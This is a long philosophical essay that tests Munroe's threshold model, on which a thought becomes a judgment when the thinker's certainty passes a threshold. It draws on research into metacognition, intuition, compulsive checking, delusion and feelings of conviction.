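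Munroe no longer has a demonstration that making a judgment harder to process can turn it back into a merely entertained thought. The experiments in which people read words before a quiz show that ease can raise confidence, and the experiments with coloured patches show that lower confidence can make people seek more information. But neither set of experiments varied how sure people felt of "ten cents" and measured whether they then checked it. In the example Munroe uses most, it is still plausible that ease produces certainty and that certainty keeps people from checking, but no experiment has successfully shown the whole sequence.

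### When certainty is a good guide

People can make these errors and still usually be right to trust their feelings. In tests of recognition memory, people's least confident answers are about as accurate as guesses, while their most confident ones are close to perfect. Several studies have also found that confidence matches accuracy well when the questions are representative of what people meet in everyday life. Koriat points out that psychologists who study metacognition sometimes choose unusual or even contrived questions on purpose, because cases in which confidence doesn't match accuracy help to show what confidence depends on. The number of experiments in which confidence misleads people therefore doesn't show how often it does so in everyday life.

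The cues work well when the things that make an answer quick, easy and consistent also tend to make it true. A woman who has lived on the same street for years can name it instantly because she has read the sign so often. Partial memories are useful too, because the parts that come to mind are more likely to be right than wrong. The cues fail when an answer comes easily for another reason, such as an advertisement she has seen many times, or when her experience is lopsided, as most people's experience of Australia is. She can also apply them to the wrong question. In one study, the faster people answered a question, the more likely they thought they were to recall that answer later, but they were actually less likely to.

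Such errors are compatible with Munroe's model because it is not an account of what it is rational to believe, and false judgments are still judgments. Someone who feels sure that Australia's capital is Sydney stops wondering, tells her friends and looks for the parliament there. When Koriat and others let people bet on their answers, the participants bet according to their confidence, whether or not they were right. If only well-founded certainty counted as judgment, those whose confidence was misplaced would not have judged anything, even though they were willing to bet money on their answers.

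Munroe needs ease to be a fair guide to truth most of the time, because that is his explanation of why the mind relies on it. In *Why Can't We Just Believe What We Want?*, he calls ease defeasible evidence, meaning evidence that other evidence can override. If ease turned out to have almost nothing to do with truth outside the laboratory, he would have no good explanation of why people came to depend on it, but a thought that felt certain enough could still end their search for an answer.

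## Must the signal be felt, and must it be about one's own thinking?

When "ten cents" feels right to the student, Munroe takes her to be having a conscious feeling that assesses her own thinking. His threshold rule could be true without either assumption. It requires only a varying quantity c that gives a sentence the role of a judgment once c exceeds t. That quantity might be an estimate about the price of the ball rather than about the student's reasoning, and she might not feel it.

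### Assessing a thought without thinking about it

Much of the dispute over what such signals are about involves animals. In a typical experiment, a macaque looks at a pattern of dots and gives one response if the pattern is dense and another if it is sparse. The monkey gets a reward for a correct response and a tedious wait for a mistake. It can also press a key to skip to the next trial, and most macaques do this more often when the pattern is hard to classify. People doing the same task behave similarly and say they skipped when they felt unsure.

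Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, argues that an animal can monitor its thinking in this way without any concept of belief or knowledge. She calls this procedural metacognition. The mind registers signs of how its processing is going, such as how long an answer takes and how many alternatives compete with it. It has learned from past successes and failures what those signs usually mean. The signs are unconscious, but they produce a conscious feeling of confidence or doubt, which guides what the animal does next. On Proust's view, a thinker can correct her course much as a cyclist corrects a wobble without thinking about her sense of balance.

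Some of her evidence comes from a 2013 experiment by Markus Paulus, Proust and Beate Sodian, in which children aged about three and a half learned which object went with which animal. The children then took a test and rated how sure they were on a scale of five smiley faces. Their ratings were no higher for pairs they remembered than for pairs they had forgotten, but they looked longer at the confident faces when they had answered correctly. Some process in them tracked how well they remembered, although they could not yet report it.

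This fits the view of Munroe, who also holds that feelings of certainty need no concepts. But Nagel (2014), in *The Meanings of Metacognition*, doubts that such a feeling can guide people unless they take it to be about one of their own mental states. She cites an experiment by Norbert Schwarz and his colleagues, who asked people to recall either six or twelve occasions on which they had behaved assertively. Those asked for twelve rated themselves as less assertive, apparently because they had found the examples hard to recall. The effect disappeared when the researchers told people that the background music was interfering with their recall.

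As in Koriat and Nussinson's experiment on effort, the effect of the feeling depended on how people explained it. Munroe would have a problem if every feeling of certainty needed an explanation before it could have any effect. The student at lunch would first have to judge that "ten cents" came easily because she knew the answer, which would bring back the regress that Munroe avoids by making the comparison automatic.

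### Certainty about the method

Dokic (2014), in *Feelings of (un)Certainty and Margins for Error*, proposes more specifically that certainty tracks the safety of the method behind a belief. A belief is safe if it is true and the method that produced it would still have given a true belief had things been slightly different. A true belief reached by a lucky guess is not safe.

Suppose that a pattern counts as dense if it has at least 100 dots, and that a woman cannot see the difference a single dot makes. Shown 150 dots, she says "dense", and she would have been right at 149 or 151 as well. Shown exactly 100, she also says "dense" and is right, but she would have said the same at 99 and been wrong. Dokic states the requirement as a margin for error:

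*If she knows by looking that a pattern of i dots is dense, then patterns of i − 1 and i + 1 dots are dense too.*

Dokic suggests that she normally feels certain only when she has this margin. She says "dense" at both 100 and 150, so the feeling has to come from something other than the mechanism that classifies the patterns. He proposes a separate mechanism that monitors the quality of the classification, perhaps by how stable it is or how blurred the image looks. He thinks the idea plausibly extends to conclusions people reach by reasoning, but says this needs more work.

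The question about Australia's capital is a hard case for that extension, because many people who answer with whichever city comes to mind feel certain even though their method is unsafe. Dokic can reply that the feeling's function is to track safety and that it sometimes fails. That reply is fair as long as such failures are unusual outside the laboratory.

Greely, who holds that even rats and mice can tell remembering from perceiving, objects to positing a separate monitoring mechanism. He uses "evaluativism" for the view that feelings such as confidence belong to a distinct, primitive mechanism with its own inputs. On this view, the inputs are cues that merely tend to accompany mental content the mechanism cannot access. He thinks neither the philosophical arguments nor the experiments give any reason to believe in such a mechanism, although the feelings may still be a form of metacognition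 that requires no concepts. If he is right, Dokic's account loses one of its two mechanisms, but Munroe's is affected much less. Munroe's rule requires certainty to vary while the sentence stays the same, which could happen even if a single process produced both.

### Estimates about the world

A more radical objection is that the signal is not about thinking at all. Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, argue that a macaque faced with a borderline pattern imagines each response, expects neither to bring a reward, and prefers to skip. On this probability account, the macaque's uncertainty is a low estimate of its chance of success. Similarly, the student who doubts "ten cents" is estimating how likely the ball is to cost that much, not assessing her own thinking.

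Experiments with capuchin monkeys provide some support for the probability account. The monkeys rarely used the skip key when there were two possible answers, and some researchers concluded that they lacked metacognition. Carruthers and a colleague suggested that they might just care less about risk, since a guess would succeed half the time. In a later version with six possible answers, where a guess succeeds about one time in six, capuchins began to skip sensibly. Proust could accept this result too. In Munroe's terms, the capuchins may have had the doubt all along but needed higher stakes before they would act on it, which is a change in t and not in c.

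Carruthers and Williams also rely on an experiment they ran with Toby Nicholson and others. Adults with and without autism did a skipping task modelled on the one for monkeys, and a separate task in which they rated their confidence. If both tasks drew on the same awareness of uncertainty, people who were good at one should tend to be good at the other, but the correlation was close to zero in both groups. Autistic participants did as well as the others at skipping but less well at rating their confidence, and skill at working out what others are thinking helped predict performance only on the rating task. Carruthers and Williams conclude that rating one's confidence means interpreting oneself much as one interprets others, whereas skipping requires only an estimate of risk.

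Carruthers and Williams admit that the finding is not conclusive, because there could be two separate kinds of metacognition. Proust more or less believes that there are. She cites the children whose eyes and ratings disagreed as evidence for metacognition without self-description, while Carruthers and Williams take a very similar mismatch in adults as evidence against it. Both sides predict a gap between what people do and what they report, so finding one cannot settle the matter.

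In *Unwitting Self-Awareness?*, Langland-Hassan explains why it is hard to settle whether the signal is about one's own thinking. He takes up the psychologist Josef Perner's argument that a monkey might skip a trial because it judges the trial to be difficult. Judging that a task is difficult need not involve self-awareness, any more than judging that a room is hot. Proust's model has one mechanism that gathers evidence for each answer and another that uses past results to adjust how much evidence is enough. Langland-Hassan observes that the second mechanism could equally well be setting the level of difficulty at which a trial is worth answering. And if controlling or calibrating another process were enough for metacognition, jumping rope would count as metacognition, because the brain constantly predicts and corrects the body's movements.

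Dokic distinguishes what a feeling responds to from what it represents. A feeling of certainty may respond to facts about the student's thinking, namely how quickly and smoothly the answer came, yet represent only that the ball costs ten cents. Carruthers and Williams mostly dispute what such states represent. The experiments on ease and repetition concern what produces them. These experiments give Munroe good reason to say that confidence depends on how thinking is going, and his threshold rule needs no metacognition beyond that.

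### A raffle and a dentist's appointment

The probability account has more trouble as an account of what certainty is. Suppose a raffle drum holds 1,000 numbered balls and someone draws one without showing it. A woman watching knows there is a one in a thousand chance that it is number 412. She will say it almost certainly isn't, but she won't tell the man holding ticket 412 that he has lost, and she will still want to see the ball. She also believes her dentist's appointment is on Tuesday, because she remembers making it. She would tell anyone who asked, and she stops thinking about it, although she gets more than one appointment in a thousand wrong.

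The woman would probably say that she knows when her appointment is but doesn't know that the ball isn't 412. If certainty were just an estimate of likelihood, she should be readier to judge that the ball is not 412 than that the appointment is on Tuesday. Spatan and Semenescu (2024), in *Feeling of Certainty and the Shiftiness of Knowledge Utterances*, confirmed that people's readiness to say that someone knows something correlates highly with how confident they feel about it. The raffle example suggests that this confidence is not the same as a calculated chance.

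A defender of the probability account might answer that people's quick estimates differ from the probabilities they work out. No other day occurs to her, so her quick estimate for Tuesday may be close to 1, whereas the raffle makes the other possibility obvious. This answer is reasonable if she has not thought about her record with appointments, but less convincing if she remembers missing one last month and still writes "Tuesday" in her diary without hesitation.

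Dokic's account has less trouble with the case. The draw could easily have produced 412, and she would still have formed the same belief about it, so the odds alone do not give her a safe belief. Her memory of the appointment does give her one, provided she would have remembered a different day if she had booked it.

The raffle is also a problem for Munroe. If c is the thinker's sense of how likely a sentence is to be true, "the bat costs $1.10" doesn't count as a judgment when the exam student is only trying out "ten cents". But "it isn't 412" does count as one, since 0.999 would pass almost any threshold. Taking c to measure how well the thinker reached the sentence solves the raffle problem but brings back the problem with the bat.

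### A feeling about the step

Shea, in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, offers a solution by attaching a feeling to the step from one thought to the next. He begins with an example from the philosopher Paul Boghossian. A gloomy man thinks "I'm having so much fun" and then finds himself thinking "but there's so much suffering in the world". The content of the first thought leads him to the second, and he has no doubt that there is suffering, but the second thought doesn't seem to him to follow from the first. In ordinary inference, people have some sense that the conclusion follows, but philosophers have found it hard to say what that sense is.

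Shea suggests that the missing ingredient in inference is a *feeling of reliability*, which arises automatically as the thinker makes the step and roughly tracks how dependable that pattern of inference is. A belief that the premises support the conclusion would lead to a regress, because it would be one more premise, and the thinker would need to appreciate that the conclusion follows from the enlarged set, and so on. Such a belief also requires a concept of support, and young children probably infer things without one. The feeling avoids the regress because nobody has to check it in turn for it to be effective.

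Compare two inferences about a card:

- If the card is green at the top, it is red at the bottom. It is green at the top. So it is red at the bottom.
- If the card is blue at the top, it is yellow at the bottom. It is not yellow at the bottom. So it is not blue at the top.

Both arguments are valid, but most people find the one about the green card smoother, and Shea thinks it feels more reliable. He expects experience of contradictions, failed predictions and other people's reactions to shape the feeling. New students of logic often accept arguments such as "if wood is less dense than water, it floats; it floats; so it is less dense than water". With practice and feedback, such arguments come less readily to them, and the one about the blue card comes more readily.

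Feelings of rightness, by contrast, concern the conclusion. They depend partly on the step, but also on other things, such as whether the conclusion is plausible or familiar. The two feelings can therefore come apart:

| | Conclusion feels right | Conclusion feels doubtful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Step feels reliable | Maya is a doctor or a lawyer, and she isn't a doctor, so she is a lawyer | Suppose the ball costs ten cents; then the bat costs $1.10 |
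| Step feels unreliable | I'm having so much fun, but there's so much suffering in the world | It is very unlikely to be 412, so it isn't 412 |

The cases of Maya and the gloomy man come from Shea. Sorting the other two cases this way is a natural extension of his idea. The exam student is sure of her inference but doubts the conclusion because she doesn't trust her starting point. The woman at the raffle is sure of the odds, but going from "very unlikely" to "it isn't" feels like a leap to her.

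Munroe's draft describes feelings of certainty as assessments of a reasoner's steps, while his threshold rule concerns the sentence she reaches. He can keep both by using Shea's distinction. The rule should compare her certainty about the sentence with the threshold t, and the felt reliability of the step should be one influence on that certainty. The rule then also gives the right result for the gloomy man, who judges that there is a great deal of suffering although he has not inferred it in a way that makes sense to him. Many judgments involve no such inference. When "fifty-six" comes to mind as the answer to seven times eight, the student has probably just remembered it.

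Shea infers the feeling about the step indirectly, from people's ratings of conclusions and from research on perception and memory. In the experiments he cites, people gave higher ratings of rightness to conclusions that followed validly, and tended to be less confident about inferences like the one about the blue card.

The feeling alone, he also writes, is not enough to turn a causal transition into "something the thinker does, a mental action". In his account, thinking the premises triggers both the tendency to draw the conclusion and the feeling. The feeling then affects how strong that tendency is, how confident the thinker becomes, and whether she pauses to reconsider. The gloomy man's weak feeling of reliability does not settle whether he drew the conclusion himself, despite its not seeming to follow, or whether it intruded on him like a tune.

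Shea neither accepts nor rejects the stronger claim that the feeling is part of what makes a transition an inference, and says it would take substantial further work to establish. The claim parallels the strong reading of Munroe, on which certainty is part of what judging is. Shea's remark about mental action would threaten Munroe's view more if a judgment had to be something a person does, but Munroe thinks a sentence can become a judgment without any act by the thinker.

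### Would an unfelt variable do?

Nagel describes a system that adjusts how much it relies on information without using feelings. As darkness falls, people depend less on sight and more on touch and hearing, and the weight they give each sense matches its current precision almost perfectly. When sight is poor, the brain's response to visual input is more spread out, which by itself reduces the influence of sight on the combined result. People may notice that seeing has become harder, but noticing this is a side effect and doesn't drive the adjustment.

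This balancing of the senses shows that an unfelt, graded quantity inside a person can determine how much she relies on something. We wouldn't call it a judgment that the eyes are unreliable, though, and Nagel does not count it as metacognition. The macaques may also be relying on an unfelt signal, since Shea notes that researchers have not firmly established whether the signals they study in animals involve feelings.

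Ordinary thinking gives a further reason to doubt that the signal must be felt. Dokic says that people often act spontaneously without any feeling of certainty, and that there may be a zone between certainty and uncertainty in which a person feels neither. Shea thinks the feeling of high reliability mostly goes unnoticed. Someone who sees rain on the window, thinks "it's raining" and picks up an umbrella has surely judged that it is raining, but she may have felt nothing in particular about the thought. Munroe could say that she had a faint feeling and did not notice it. That may be true, but a feeling too faint for anyone to detect explains no more than an unfelt variable would.

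Suppose two women outside the bakery both think "the shop is closed". In each, some internal quantity passes a threshold when she sees the dark window. Each stops wondering, tells her companion, infers that there will be no bread, and turns back. One of them also feels sure, and the other feels nothing. Anyone who thinks that a thought is a judgment because of what it does should count both thoughts as judgments. The threshold rule concerns the *gating signal*, the internal variable, felt or not, that determines whether a person relies on a thought. A feeling of certainty may be that variable, or it may be how the person experiences it.

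People can still use feelings in ways that they could not use a hidden variable. In one of Dokic's examples, a contestant wins money for each correct answer and loses twice as much for each mistake, so she decides to press the key only when she feels certain. She could not follow that plan without access to how certain she was. Likewise, the student who distrusts her feeling about "ten cents" because such puzzles are usually traps needs access to that feeling. Schwarz's participants could blame the music only for a difficulty that they had noticed. Shea adds that when people discover through reflection that they have a bad habit of inference, a feeling of unreliability can serve as a warning the next time they fall into it.

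In all these cases, the person deliberately uses or overrules the signal. Even then, she may need only access to the signal, not a feeling. If she somehow just knew that her certainty was low, without feeling it, she could follow the contestant's plan equally well. So experience is essential to the part of Munroe's model that describes what it is like to be convinced, and people usually rely on it to examine and correct their certainty. But ending a search, prompting an assertion and supplying a premise seem to require only the gating signal.

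If the signal does not have to be felt, the rule can become trivial. If the gating signal is defined as whatever makes a person rely on a thought, then saying that she relies on the thought when the signal is high enough explains nothing. Researchers would have to identify the signal independently of that effect, such as by what raises and lowers it, and show that the same signal affects several things, including whether she keeps looking, what she tells others and what she infers.

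What confidence ratings measure also becomes less clear. Most of the evidence about when people stop thinking consists of such ratings. In the experiments with coloured patches, the ratings were probably correlated with the gating signal, since they helped to predict when people would look again. Nicholson's near-zero correlation suggests that this may not always be so. Researchers could test this by telling people that background music makes puzzles feel easier than they are. If people then rated "ten cents" as less certain but still handed it in unchecked, something other than the certainty they reported would be ending the search.

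## Is a thought that feels certain and acts like a judgment really a judgment?

On the strong reading of Munroe's model, a thought is a judgment when the thinker's certainty makes it function as one. If people felt less sure of the answer "ten cents" but still gave it without checking, their behaviour would not match their certainty. People who follow a hunch against their own reasoning, keep checking a locked door or have delusions all seem to show a similar mismatch, though a defender of the model has a reply to each case.

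### Following an intuition one thinks is wrong

In *The Empirical Case for Acquiescing to Intuition*, Walco and Risen (2016) gave people three envelopes, one containing $5. Each person guessed which envelope held the money and wrote their name on it. The researchers then offered to exchange it for both of the others, which would raise the chance of winning from one in three to two in three. A comparison group chose between one randomly selected envelope and the other two. Among people who said that two envelopes gave the better chance, those who had put their name on an envelope were more likely than the comparison group to choose just one.

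The researchers call this acquiescence. A person has a faulty intuition, recognises that it is faulty, and follows it anyway. They looked for it in two other games as well:

| Game | What tends to feel right | What the odds favour | People who identified the better option | Effect of the intuition on their choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drawing a red marble | A tray with 10 red marbles out of 100 | A tray with 1 red marble out of 9 | 190 of 201 | Not significant (p = 0.16) |
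| Envelopes | Keeping the chosen envelope | Taking the other two | 118 of 150 | Significant (p = 0.025) |
| Blackjack, holding 13 against a dealer's 4 | Taking another card | Taking no more cards | 190 of 197 | Significant (p < 0.001) |

A later study used a decision from American football. A team that is ahead has one attempt left to gain four yards. It can punt (kick the ball away) or go for the yards and risk losing the ball on the spot. The Association for Psychological Science's *Intuition May Overpower Probability in Decision Making* reports that 205 people read a version in which the odds favoured going for the yards. Of these, 81 felt that punting was better but recognised that going for the yards was the rational choice. More than half of the 81 punted. Across the four studies, between 30 and just over 50 per cent of people with faulty intuitions acquiesced, meaning that they followed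 the intuition despite recognising that it was wrong.

Walco thinks an intuition can still feel true after a person has identified it as false. If so, someone may feel fairly certain of both "punting is safer" and "going for it wins more often". Munroe's rule applies to each thought separately, so both could be judgments, and the person would be inconsistent. People do contradict themselves, but Munroe relies on correcting thoughts to explain how people resist answering "ten cents". Here people apparently had the correcting thought, were sure enough of it to give it as their answer, and still acted on the intuition. So a correcting thought can pass the threshold without determining what the person does.

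Munroe could also deny that the intuition was a judgment. The researchers asked what people should choose "based only on reason", and someone can report which choice is statistically better without accepting that this applies to her. Walco suggests that people acquiesce more readily when they can persuade themselves that their situation is special. Or a woman may judge the odds correctly and keep her envelope because she would hate to have given away the winning one. To separate these explanations, researchers could ask her to choose on behalf of a stranger who will never learn which envelope she gave up. If she still kept the one with her name on it, regret would be a less likely explanation.

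### Checking a door one says is locked

A man with obsessive-compulsive disorder might lock his door, try the handle and feel it hold. He tells his wife that the door is locked. Halfway down the path he goes back to try the handle, and a minute later he goes back again. He says he knows it is locked, but it doesn't *feel* locked.

The man on his way to the airport might have stopped worrying if he had seen the oven switched off, but the man at the door has just seen what he needed to see, and seeing it again does not help.

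The simplest reply to Munroe's case is that he has not judged that the door is locked. Either his certainty is abnormally low or his threshold is abnormally high, so the question stays open and he keeps checking. What he tells his wife may express a related judgment, such as that he turned the key or that anyone else would be satisfied by now.

That reply has a testable consequence. Suppose his sister phones to say that she is bringing a parcel and will leave it in the hall. If he has no view about whether the door is locked, he should tell her that she may or may not be able to get in. If he tells her without hesitation to borrow the neighbour's key, he is using "the door is locked" as a premise. If he would also refuse an even bet that the door is open, the thought would be doing most of what a judgment does, and only his checking would be inconsistent with one. It would then seem more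 accurate to say that he has judged that the door is locked and has a compulsion to check it.

Munroe could accept this by separating the gating signal from the feeling. The man's signal might be high enough for him to assert the sentence and reason from it, even though the feeling that normally goes with it is missing. This keeps a threshold rule but gives up the claim that the thought gets its role from the certainty he experiences. Alternatively, leaving the door alone may have a different threshold from the other effects. People who check compulsively may also differ from one another, and some might hesitate over what to tell the sister.

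### Conviction in delusion

A person with Capgras delusion insists that an impostor has taken the place of someone close to her. Wilkinson (2014) describes other patients who say that the person they see in the mirror is someone else, or that an old friend is following them in constantly changing disguises. Sullivan-Bissett (2024), in *Delusion*, defines delusions as beliefs that are based on inadequate evidence and resist counterevidence.

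But many patients do surprisingly little about what they claim. In 1911 the psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler observed that patients who said they were kings or emperors mostly carried on with ordinary work. People with Cotard delusion say they are dead. Frankish (2014) points out in *Are Delusions Acceptances?* that most of them do not arrange their own funerals, although one early patient did. He doubts anyone would guess what they thought if they did not say so.

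In *Delusions as Acceptances*, Dub argues that delusions are acceptances rather than beliefs, and that people form them because of pathological cognitive feelings. In Frankish's sense of the term, to accept a claim is to commit oneself to defending it, reasoning from it and acting on it. A lawyer can accept that her client is innocent while privately thinking that he did it. Frankish regards acceptance as active and reflective, whereas Dub notes that people seldom form delusions voluntarily. Dub compares a delusion to something people suppose over dinner for the sake of argument, except that the patient no longer realizes she is only supposing it.

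If Dub is right, a powerful feeling can produce something other than a judgment, but that feeling may not be certainty. Dub (2014), in *Delusion and Emotion*, describes the usual explanation of Capgras delusion, which begins with an extremely powerful feeling of unfamiliarity. A woman looks at her husband, and he seems like a stranger. Her feeling is about the man, while Munroe's rule is about how sure she is of the sentence "this is not my husband". He could seem very unfamiliar to her and she could still doubt the sentence. So Dub's account challenges Munroe only if patients are also highly certain of what they say, as they often appear to be.

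In *The causal role argument against doxasticism about delusions*, Miyazono and Bortolotti (2014) set out the two premises of the argument from inaction: delusions do not have the causal role of beliefs, and nothing can be a belief without that role. They think both premises can be resisted.

In 2005, Tim Bayne and Elisabeth Pacherie defended the view that delusions are beliefs. They were responding to Gregory Currie, who had proposed that a Capgras patient merely imagines that an impostor has replaced his wife and mistakes this imagining for a belief. They appealed to a dispositional account, on which to believe something is to be disposed to act, speak and feel in certain ways. A disposition can be present without showing itself. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, and a patient might be disposed to call the police but hold back for fear of being hospitalized.

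Maura Tumulty objects in *Delusions and Dispositionalism about Belief* that this defence has to give everyday norms a large part in determining what counts as a belief. She argues that deluded people will then not count as believing their delusions. For example, we would have to decide whether the patient who calmly eats dinner with the supposed impostor has a good enough excuse for not acting on his delusion, and by ordinary standards he may not.

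Malmgren, in *Beliefs as Dispositions to Make Judgments*, suggests a way to defend the dispositions without relying on excuses. Capgras delusion very plausibly results from damage or some other impairment, which can block inferences that a belief would otherwise lead to. This reply is promising for patients whose delusion comes from an injury. But it needs an independent account of what blocks the inferences, because otherwise someone could defend any idle thought as a belief whose inferences are blocked.

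Lisa Bortolotti defends a modest version of the view that delusions are beliefs in *In Defence of Modest Doxasticism About Delusions* (2011) and elsewhere. She argues that delusions do not look very different from the irrational beliefs of healthy people. Dub replies that these irrational states may not be beliefs either, and that many personal, ideological and religious convictions may also be acceptances. The reply is consistent, but it excludes much of what people normally call "belief".

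Munroe's model could fit either view. If the patient's certainty passes the threshold and an impairment blocks the usual effects, she judges that her husband is an impostor. If her mind keeps the thought within a limited scope, as it does with a supposition, she does not judge this, however certain she feels. To find out which is correct, someone would have to remove whatever might be blocking the effects. If the patient had been held back by fear of going to hospital, she should act on the delusion once she felt safe. If she had no fear, was not too listless to act and still treated her husband much as before, a limited scope would explain this better. Until there is a way to tell the two apart in advance, delusion neither supports the model nor counts clearly against it.

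### Does an inner sentence settle the question?

Carruthers would deny that the inner sentence is a judgment even in the ordinary case, where the woman outside the bakery feels sure, stops wondering and turns back. In *The Illusion of Conscious Thought* (2017), he argues that episodic thoughts, such as judgments and decisions, are always unconscious. In a piece for Oxford University Press, he writes that conscious reflection consists entirely of sensory-like events such as images, memories and inner speech, and that beliefs and decisions, which are never conscious themselves, select and manipulate those events.

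Carruthers's best-known argument for this concerns decisions. According to Vierkant's *How Do You Know That You Settled a Question?*, philosophers commonly assume that a person acquires an intention by settling the question of what to do. Carruthers uses this assumption to argue that nobody acquires an intention consciously, even when she states it in inner speech. For example, a man may say to himself "I'll give up smoking". Saying this does not by itself stop him from buying cigarettes. It affects what he does only because he believes he has made a decision and wants to keep to it. So something that happens after he says the sentence settles what he will do, unless he had already decided before he said it.

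Applied to judgment, the argument runs as follows:

1. A judgment settles a question. Once the woman has judged that the shop is closed, she does not also have to decide whether to treat it as closed.
2. An inner sentence does not settle the question by itself. It affects what she infers and does only after further unconscious processes have interpreted it and put it to use.
3. So the inner sentence is not the judgment.
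4. The event that does settle the question happens unconsciously, either before the sentence or after it.

Munroe has to accept that inner speech needs further processing, because he says the same of the "six" that a person repeats in mental arithmetic. But he can deny that the sentence therefore settles nothing. Any mental state needs further processes to have effects. The woman's standing belief that the bakery is on the corner has no effect until she retrieves it and combines it with a wish for bread, but we still count it as a belief.

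The argument therefore depends on what kind of processing comes next. When an umpire calls a player out, the call settles the matter, even though the scorer still has to hear it and write it down. Carruthers thinks an inner sentence is more like a spectator's shout of "out", which doesn't settle the matter because the umpire has yet to rule. The man who wants to stop smoking seems to be an example, since his sentence depends on a further belief and a desire.

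Munroe answers that monitoring and control give the sentence its role directly. If the woman is certain enough, she infers that there will be no bread, without needing to believe that she has made a judgment or to want to be consistent with it. This removes the extra reasoning that makes the smoker's case convincing. But the sentence itself still does not settle the question as an umpire's call does, because the same sentence with less certainty would have settled nothing. In Munroe's model, the comparison of her certainty with her threshold settles the question, and that comparison is automatic and presumably unconscious.

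Munroe can reply that whatever makes something a judgment need not itself be the judgment. A swearing-in ceremony makes someone a president, but the ceremony is not the president. In the same way, an unconscious comparison might make the woman's conscious sentence a judgment. This answers step 3 well but concedes much of step 4, because the thinker is then conscious of what she judges but not of the event that makes it a judgment. Munroe can accept this, since he already thinks people do not control their judgments by an act of will.

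The remaining disagreement is about which state people reason from afterwards. When the woman infers that there will be no bread, she may be using the sentence in her working memory, or a wordless belief that formed at the same time. Researchers could test this by asking people to work through a chain of inferences while repeating an irrelevant word aloud, which makes inner speech difficult. If people drew the conclusions just as well, they probably wouldn't need the sentence. If they failed, inner speech would be necessary, although Carruthers could still say that it only supplies material for unconscious thought. Munroe's view is most plausible for tasks such as exact arithmetic, where he thinks people have no wordless thought to use instead.

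### Conviction without the role

Munroe and Carruthers both think that what a mental state does is important to whether it is a judgment. Smithies rejects this in *Belief as a Feeling of Conviction*. On his view, to believe something is to feel convinced of it, or to be disposed to feel convinced, regardless of its other effects. He takes a judgment to be an occurrent feeling of conviction and counts it as one kind of belief. It need not result from deliberation, since it may simply strike someone that she has left her wallet at home.

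Conviction in this sense is more than a high degree of confidence. Smithies recalls that in November 2020 he felt doubtful that Biden would beat Trump, then more and more confident as the votes came in, and finally convinced. He thinks different norms apply to confidence and conviction, because it can be reasonable to be highly confident of something while knowing that one does not know it, but it is irrational to believe it outright. This fits the woman at the raffle, who is confident but not convinced that the ball isn't 412, and her case is a problem for Munroe's threshold. But Smithies says he sees no way to explain the difference in more basic terms, whereas a threshold would at least offer an account of how confidence leads to conviction.

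Smithies's main argument against functionalism starts from David Lewis, himself a functionalist. Lewis imagined a madman who feels pain as other people do, although his pain has very different causes and effects. He allowed that beliefs could be like this too. On his account, the madman is in pain because he has the kind of physical state that plays pain's normal role in the rest of his population. Smithies asks about a mad Martian who is the only member of his population. There is nobody else in whom his state plays the normal role, so Lewis has to deny that the Martian believes anything. Yet it seems possible to imagine him feeling convinced of something.

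Smithies then describes Karl, who feels convinced that an impostor has replaced his spouse. Unlike real patients with Capgras delusion, Karl has a conviction with none of the effects of a belief. He does not feel anxious and has no inclination to call the police. Smithies argues that Karl is still irrational, because he violates the norms for beliefs by having little evidence for his conviction and no motivation to act on it. Merely imagining or accepting something without evidence is not irrational in this way. Smithies concludes that Karl's conviction, like every feeling of conviction, is a belief. *A new defence of doxasticism about delusions*, by Clutton, also appeals to what believing is like to defend the view that delusions are beliefs.

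This is a serious problem for Dub if patients do feel convinced. An acceptance needs no evidence, so calling a delusion an acceptance leaves it unclear what is irrational about it. But a person can be irrational without having the corresponding belief. If someone is terrified of a spider he knows is harmless, we can call his fear unreasonable without supposing that he believes the spider is dangerous. Karl's conviction might similarly be an unreasonable feeling that has not become a belief. Smithies would answer that the norms Karl violates are exactly those for belief, including the norm that he should act accordingly. Someone who thinks that belief requires a role will doubt that the norm about action applies to Karl's feeling.

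Malmgren, responding to an earlier version of Smithies's view, questions whether such norms apply to a state that the mind's normal design cuts off from everything else. She finds it implausible that rationality would require people to do something they could do only by substantially rebuilding their minds. Smithies holds that a believer ought to meet the norms whether or not he can. The argument about Karl depends largely on this disagreement. Malmgren also thinks Smithies describes his cases too sparsely to show what is really possible.

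Karl's case is hard to describe in detail. If his conviction has none of the usual effects, he cannot tell anyone about it or reason from it, and it would not even lead him to say to himself that his wife has gone. It is then hard to see what makes his feeling conviction rather than a vague unease that happens to accompany a sentence about his wife. Smithies thinks conviction has its own felt character, which distinguishes it from doubt and varies with what the person is convinced of, but Karl's case will do little to persuade anyone sceptical of this claim.

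The views give different answers about people described earlier:

| Person | What she or he feels | What the thought does | A judgment if conviction is what counts? | A judgment if the role is what counts? | A judgment on the strong reading? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Woman at the bakery | Sure | Everything usual | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Woman at the bakery who feels nothing | Nothing | Everything usual | No | Yes | Only if an unfelt signal counts as certainty |
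| Karl | Convinced | Nothing | Yes | No | No |
| Man at the locked door | Unsure | He asserts it and reasons from it, but keeps checking | No | Partly | No |

Smithies could add that the woman who feels nothing still has a standing belief if she would feel convinced when she considered the matter. But if she could never feel convinced of anything, his view implies that she has no beliefs, even if she shops sensibly. That is as hard to accept as the claim that Karl has none. The strong reading has part of each problem because it requires both a feeling and a role. The weak reading avoids both problems because it concerns only what certainty does.

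### Which effects does a judgment need?

Even if a mental state counts as a judgment because of its role, it need not have every effect on the list. A person can judge something and then say nothing, do nothing, or forget it. If a brain injury prevents the woman from storing new memories, she may forget within a minute that the shop is closed, but she still judged that it was.

Ending inquiry is a less reliable sign of judgment than Munroe's model implies. When Ackerman's participants withdrew their answers, they stopped inquiring without judging anything, and a mathematician convinced by her proof may still check it again because a journal expects her to.

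Malmgren distinguishes several ways to define belief by a set of dispositions. On a pure cluster view, a person needs enough of the dispositions, but no particular one. On the hybrid view, which she finds most attractive, some dispositions are essential and the person must also have enough of the others. Suppose a judgment needs at least three of the five effects. Then 16 combinations qualify, and two judgments might have only one effect in common. If serving as a premise is essential and at least two of the other four effects are also required, 11 combinations qualify, and all judgments share at least that essential effect.

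Counting a mental state's effects is not enough to tell whether it is a judgment. A lawyer who accepts that her client is innocent may produce four of the five effects of a judgment: in court she asserts his innocence, argues from it and acts on it, and she may have stopped asking whether he did it. But if he offered to look after her children, she would remember the evidence and refuse. She has not judged that he is innocent, because she relies on his innocence only for the purposes of the trial.

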